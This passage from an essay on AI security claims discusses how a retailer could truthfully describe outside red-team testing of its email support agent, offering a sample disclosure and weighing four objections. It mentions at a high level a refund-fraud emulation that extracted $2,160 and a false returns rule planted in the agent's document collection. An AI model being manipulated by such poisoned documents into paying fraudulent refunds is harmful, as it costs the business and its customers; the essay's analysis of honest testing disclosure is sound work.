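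A false statement to an insurer can be expensive. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had been hit by ransomware. Travelers alleged that the company had wrongly stated on its application that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The two sides soon agreed to cancel the policy. If the retailer writes "independently red-teamed" on an insurance form and means a scan, it could discover what the insurer took the phrase to mean only after an attack, when it needs the coverage.

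### A minimum claim for the support agent

The retailer could publish the following paragraph after the emulation, the repairs and a retest. The testing firm's name, like the dates, is invented.

> From 13 to 23 April 2026, Fenwick Testing, an outside firm that we paid, imitated a small refund-fraud ring attacking our live email support agent (version 3.2). The testers had $500, two customer accounts and 40 order numbers that we gave them. They aimed to take $5,000 before our staff stopped them, and they took $2,160. We have since changed how the agent pays refunds, and the same attack failed in all 20 attempts on version 3.3 in June. Fenwick did not test attacks by employees or suppliers, attacks by telephone, or our website's login page, and other attacks may still work. Fenwick has approved this statement and will confirm it on request. We will withdraw it on 31 December 2026, or sooner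 if we change the agent's model, tools or refund rules.

The paragraph is clear without the words "red team". It includes the dates, scope and gaps, as the DORA attestation does, and adds the result, which the attestation omits. Like the proposed top-tier specifications, it describes the attacker by resources. A customer can ask Fenwick whether the paragraph is true, an insurer can ask for the full report, and a regulator can compare the paragraph with the payment records.

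The retailer may not want to publish it. A competitor with a worse agent could advertise that its own "withstood 520 attacks", and many customers would prefer the competitor. This is the lemons problem again, and better wording won't solve it. Someone with enough power, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large business customer, would have to demand the same details from both companies.

### Four objections

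Companies will learn to satisfy any standard as cheaply as possible. Gekker and colleagues warn that compliance can become "a box-checking exercise", in which organisations improve their scores without improving their defences. The model paragraph could be misused in this way. A retailer could hire testers to imitate one bored teenager with $5, report that the teenager failed, and fill in every detail correctly. Customers would see the $5 figure, but many wouldn't know that a real ring spends more. DORA requires an official to approve the scenarios, but a small retailer has no such official. Its insurer or biggest customer could approve the choice of attacker instead, but without such approval this objection largely succeeds.

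Standards can also protect large firms from competition. If the retailer had insisted on CREST's accreditation for testing AI systems, it could have chosen from only four firms in early November. A skilled two-person firm that specialises in prompt injection might not have the ordinary penetration-testing accreditation that CREST also requires. Even the Commission lets banks hire testers who fall short of the requirements in exceptional circumstances, provided the banks record how they will manage the risk.

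The sample paragraph requires no accreditation and costs almost nothing to write. A small shop that can afford only a scan could publish a shorter version: "On 4 May we sent 520 stock prompts to our chatbot's model, without its tools, and an automated judge found no harmful replies. We did not test refunds." This is as honest as the longer version. Requiring accurate descriptions would therefore give large firms little advantage, unlike requiring every shop to buy an emulation.

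The worry about revealing weaknesses is more serious. Thieves can also read the paragraph and learn that Fenwick never tried the telephone. The retailer can reduce the danger by publishing only after the repairs, describing the untested parts in broad terms, and leaving out the method. The paragraph doesn't mention, for example, that a false returns rule got into the document collection. But if the retailer knows that its telephone staff never check callers' identities, it should fix that before drawing attention to the telephone. If a gap can't be closed quickly, it is better to use STREAM's arrangement, in which the retailer gives the details to a third party that publicly confirms the summary is fair.

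Finally, the statement will go out of date. The retailer may change its agent, and criminals will get better tools even if it doesn't. AI models became so much better at hacking between July and November 2026 that an emulation from April is weaker evidence of what $500 can buy in December. The expiry date is a crude remedy, and six months after a retest may already be too long. Small changes to the agent's instructions are harder to handle, since withdrawing the statement after every edit would make it useless. The retailer could repeat Fenwick's attack as a scan after each edit and keep the statement up as long as the attack fails. After adding a new model, a new tool or a higher refund limit, it should hire new testers, or withdraw the statement if it can't afford them.
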